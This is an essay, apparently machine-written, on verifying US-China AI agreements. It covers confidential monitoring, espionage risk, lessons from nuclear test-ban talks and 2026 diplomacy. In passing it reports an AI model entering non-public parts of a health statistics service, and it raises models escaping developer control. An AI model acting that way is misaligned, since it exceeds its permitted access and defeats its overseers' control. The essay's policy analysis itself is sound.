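Privacy-preserving verification applies the idea behind the missile sensor to computing. Amodo calls the general approach *structured transparency*. The parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, and they withhold everything else, including model parameters, customer data and unrelated infrastructure details. Some Chinese scholars favour it too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

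A confidential monitoring method can make an agreement possible even if it leaks some secrets. Suppose the monitoring state needs an 80% chance of detecting a violation, and the inspected state will accept up to 40 points of exposure on some scale of lost secrets. With ordinary inspections, each percentage point of detection adds one point of exposure, so an adequate check would expose 80 points and no agreement is possible. If a confidential method reduced this to 0.4 points of exposure for each percentage point, an adequate check would expose 32 points, and both sides could accept it.

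How far the burden of monitoring can fall depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for agreements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their work to AI. Missile silos are easy to see and have no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres between the two because they are large and conspicuous, but a single cluster may serve paying customers, researchers and an intelligence agency.

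Governments can also reduce the access they need by choosing a broader rule. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, so nobody would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. The cost to the economy might have been far too high. Similarly, a cap on every large training run would spare inspectors from establishing each run's purpose, but it would also stop harmless runs.

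Another option is a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, as the proposed AI inspector would do with a yes-or-no answer. In principle this avoids the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it, as the CIA did in Iraq.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets feared that the inspectors would be spies. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

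The Americans had asked for as many as 20 inspections in 1961 and had reduced the number as seismology improved. Better science had narrowed the dispute but could not settle it. If 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and 10 of them were secret tests, three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would have done better by using other evidence to choose the sites.

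A seismologist can estimate such chances but cannot tell a government whether 27% is enough to deter cheating, or whether 53% is worth the extra risk of espionage. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, as well as the numbers. That August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where verification would have required inspectors.

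Opponents of an agreement can exploit this uncertainty. For example, a state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how much this helps a state cheat depends on the geology, the construction work and the other evidence it would leave. Opponents of a complete test ban could assume the technique would work well, while supporters could stress how difficult it would be to carry out.

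Daley expects arguments about compute thresholds similar to those in Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly and with what probability. Opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it was unverifiable.

### Better analysis and better spying

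Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, raised a more fundamental objection in August 2026. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. AI could help inspectors find an undeclared run in the monitoring data, but the same AI could also extract secrets from it. A series of reports on a laboratory's total computing might reveal how often it runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model would be ready.

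This could start a vicious circle. A government that fears such analysis provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, and stricter monitoring makes the first government more afraid of espionage. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system could make an agreement less likely.

Daley's objection holds if AI improves espionage faster than it improves detection, but he does not estimate either rate. In the earlier illustration, if better analysis detected 50% more from the same access but also doubled the exposure from that access, an 80% chance of detection would require about 43 points of exposure instead of 32, which is more than the inspected state will accept. If the better analysis increased exposure by only 20%, the requirement would fall to about 26 points and an agreement would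 become easier.

Daley proposes a remedy called *filterability*. The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this does not show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

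Some technical methods answer his objection better than others. As long as the cryptography holds, a future AI could learn nothing from a zero-knowledge proof beyond the claim it proves. The number and timing of the proofs could still reveal how often a laboratory trains models, but the operator could avoid this by sending one combined report every month, whether or not it had trained anything.

Power readings and copies of network traffic carry a much greater risk, because a rival could store them and later reanalyse them with better software. Keeping the recordings inside the data centre, and then proving that its computers have erased them, would reduce this risk.

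A complete inventory of a country's chips is sensitive because a rival could use it to estimate how much computing power the country could turn to military use. The country could instead prove only that its total was below a limit, but inspectors would then find it harder to notice that particular chips had gone missing.

None of these methods restricts what a government can infer from satellites, spies and published documents. But governments already analyse this material without a monitoring agreement, so only the additional information from monitoring should count against such an agreement. Daley's objection is strongest against systems that collect detailed records in one place and weakest against those that release only narrow answers, though the latter generally need more development.

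Daley also wants the two countries to test the methods together before they take fixed positions. A Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

### When monitoring is worth accepting

A shared danger may give two governments a reason to agree to monitoring, which even perfect technology cannot do. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, despite their rivalry over chips and supply chains. If an AI system escaped its developers' control or helped terrorists make a biological weapon, people in both countries could suffer, so each government has an interest in the other's precautions.

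Both governments must also doubt that they can win outright. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is plausible if each side expects the other to keep developing AI and neither believes a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. Such an exchange requires less of them than a cap on AI development, because both can keep developing AI while avoiding being taken by surprise.

Monitoring must give warning early enough to be useful. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rough estimate for Grok 4, would take a cluster of 100,000 chips nearly five months, so even monthly checks could reveal it well before it finished. A much smaller run could finish between checks, and someone might copy the model before inspectors knew it existed.

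The leading country has the least reason to accept monitoring. Suppose a lasting monopoly would be worth 100 to the leader. Monitoring would give it advance warning of a rival's projects, worth 5, but end any hope of a monopoly. The leader should refuse if it thinks its chance of a monopoly without monitoring is above 5%. A government that overestimates its own laboratories could therefore reject an agreement that would have benefited it.

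A state that is behind in AI gains more from warnings than the leader does, but it may want to hide how far behind it is, as Britain hid its low stocks in the 1930s. It may also worry that inspectors will discover which shortages are holding it back and so help the leader choose its next export controls.

Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections in the Cold War partly because its society was easier to observe. Building permits, company announcements and journalists already reveal a lot about American data centres, so inspections would probably reveal less new information about the United States than about China. This gives the United States, as the current leader, a reason to want inspections and China a reason to be wary of them.

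Domestic politics can also affect whether governments agree to arms control. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

India and many countries in the Global South care most about who can use the leading models and on what terms, according to GCSP. Most of these governments have no leading laboratory to protect, so they might accept inspections in return for reliable access to chips and models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need their help, because companies can rent computing in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. But a country that admitted inspectors on its own could lose customers to a neighbour that did not, so it would have good reason to insist that its neighbours join too.

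### What AI companies asked for

Companies face a similar problem. A company that slows down alone could lose ground to a less careful competitor, and it cannot reliably check whether its competitors have slowed down too.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They worried most about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

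The signers of the statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, supported by a third party, rather than a pause itself. Signing therefore required little of them, so it is weak evidence that the companies would accept strict limits. It is better evidence that many people inside the companies would welcome verification, even though they know how much an inspector might learn.

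IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical expertise together.

### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. But the US government had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

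In September, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The US proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

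The two announcements used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI". The difference is small, but a treaty would need the two governments to agree on much harder definitions.

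China's government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Trump administration also supports dialogue, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

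The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more practical agenda in a speech on 10 November. He said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, what they would report through it or what should happen after a warning.

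Those details matter because incidents vary widely. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The company found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. Nothing published about the channel indicates whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar intrusion into a Chinese system. Warnings also involve the transparency-security trade-off. A government that reports how a model escaped may reveal what the model can do, but if it stays silent, the other side could mistake an accident for an attack.

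Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on foreign data centres took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Reuters account published there mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor progress on the incident channel, although the governments had promised an exchange by the end of the month.

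*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify. A satellite can show a missile launch but not whether an officer considered the decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation, and neither country is likely to open its command systems to the other.

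Bessent's other remarks suggest that the administration still hopes to stay ahead. He said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. By Daley's reasoning, a government with this outlook has little incentive to accept monitoring of its own training runs. It has a stronger incentive to exchange warnings about accidents, because doing so does not require it to give up its lead.

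Cooperation that reveals less may be easier to start. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends exchanging methods for testing models and for keeping them inside secure environments. It adopts a suggestion by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two countries take "parallel" action, with each reducing the risks at home. This would not require inspections, but neither country could be sure that the other had acted.

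In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn broad safety goals into claims that each country could check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. They caution that some methods are much less mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies.
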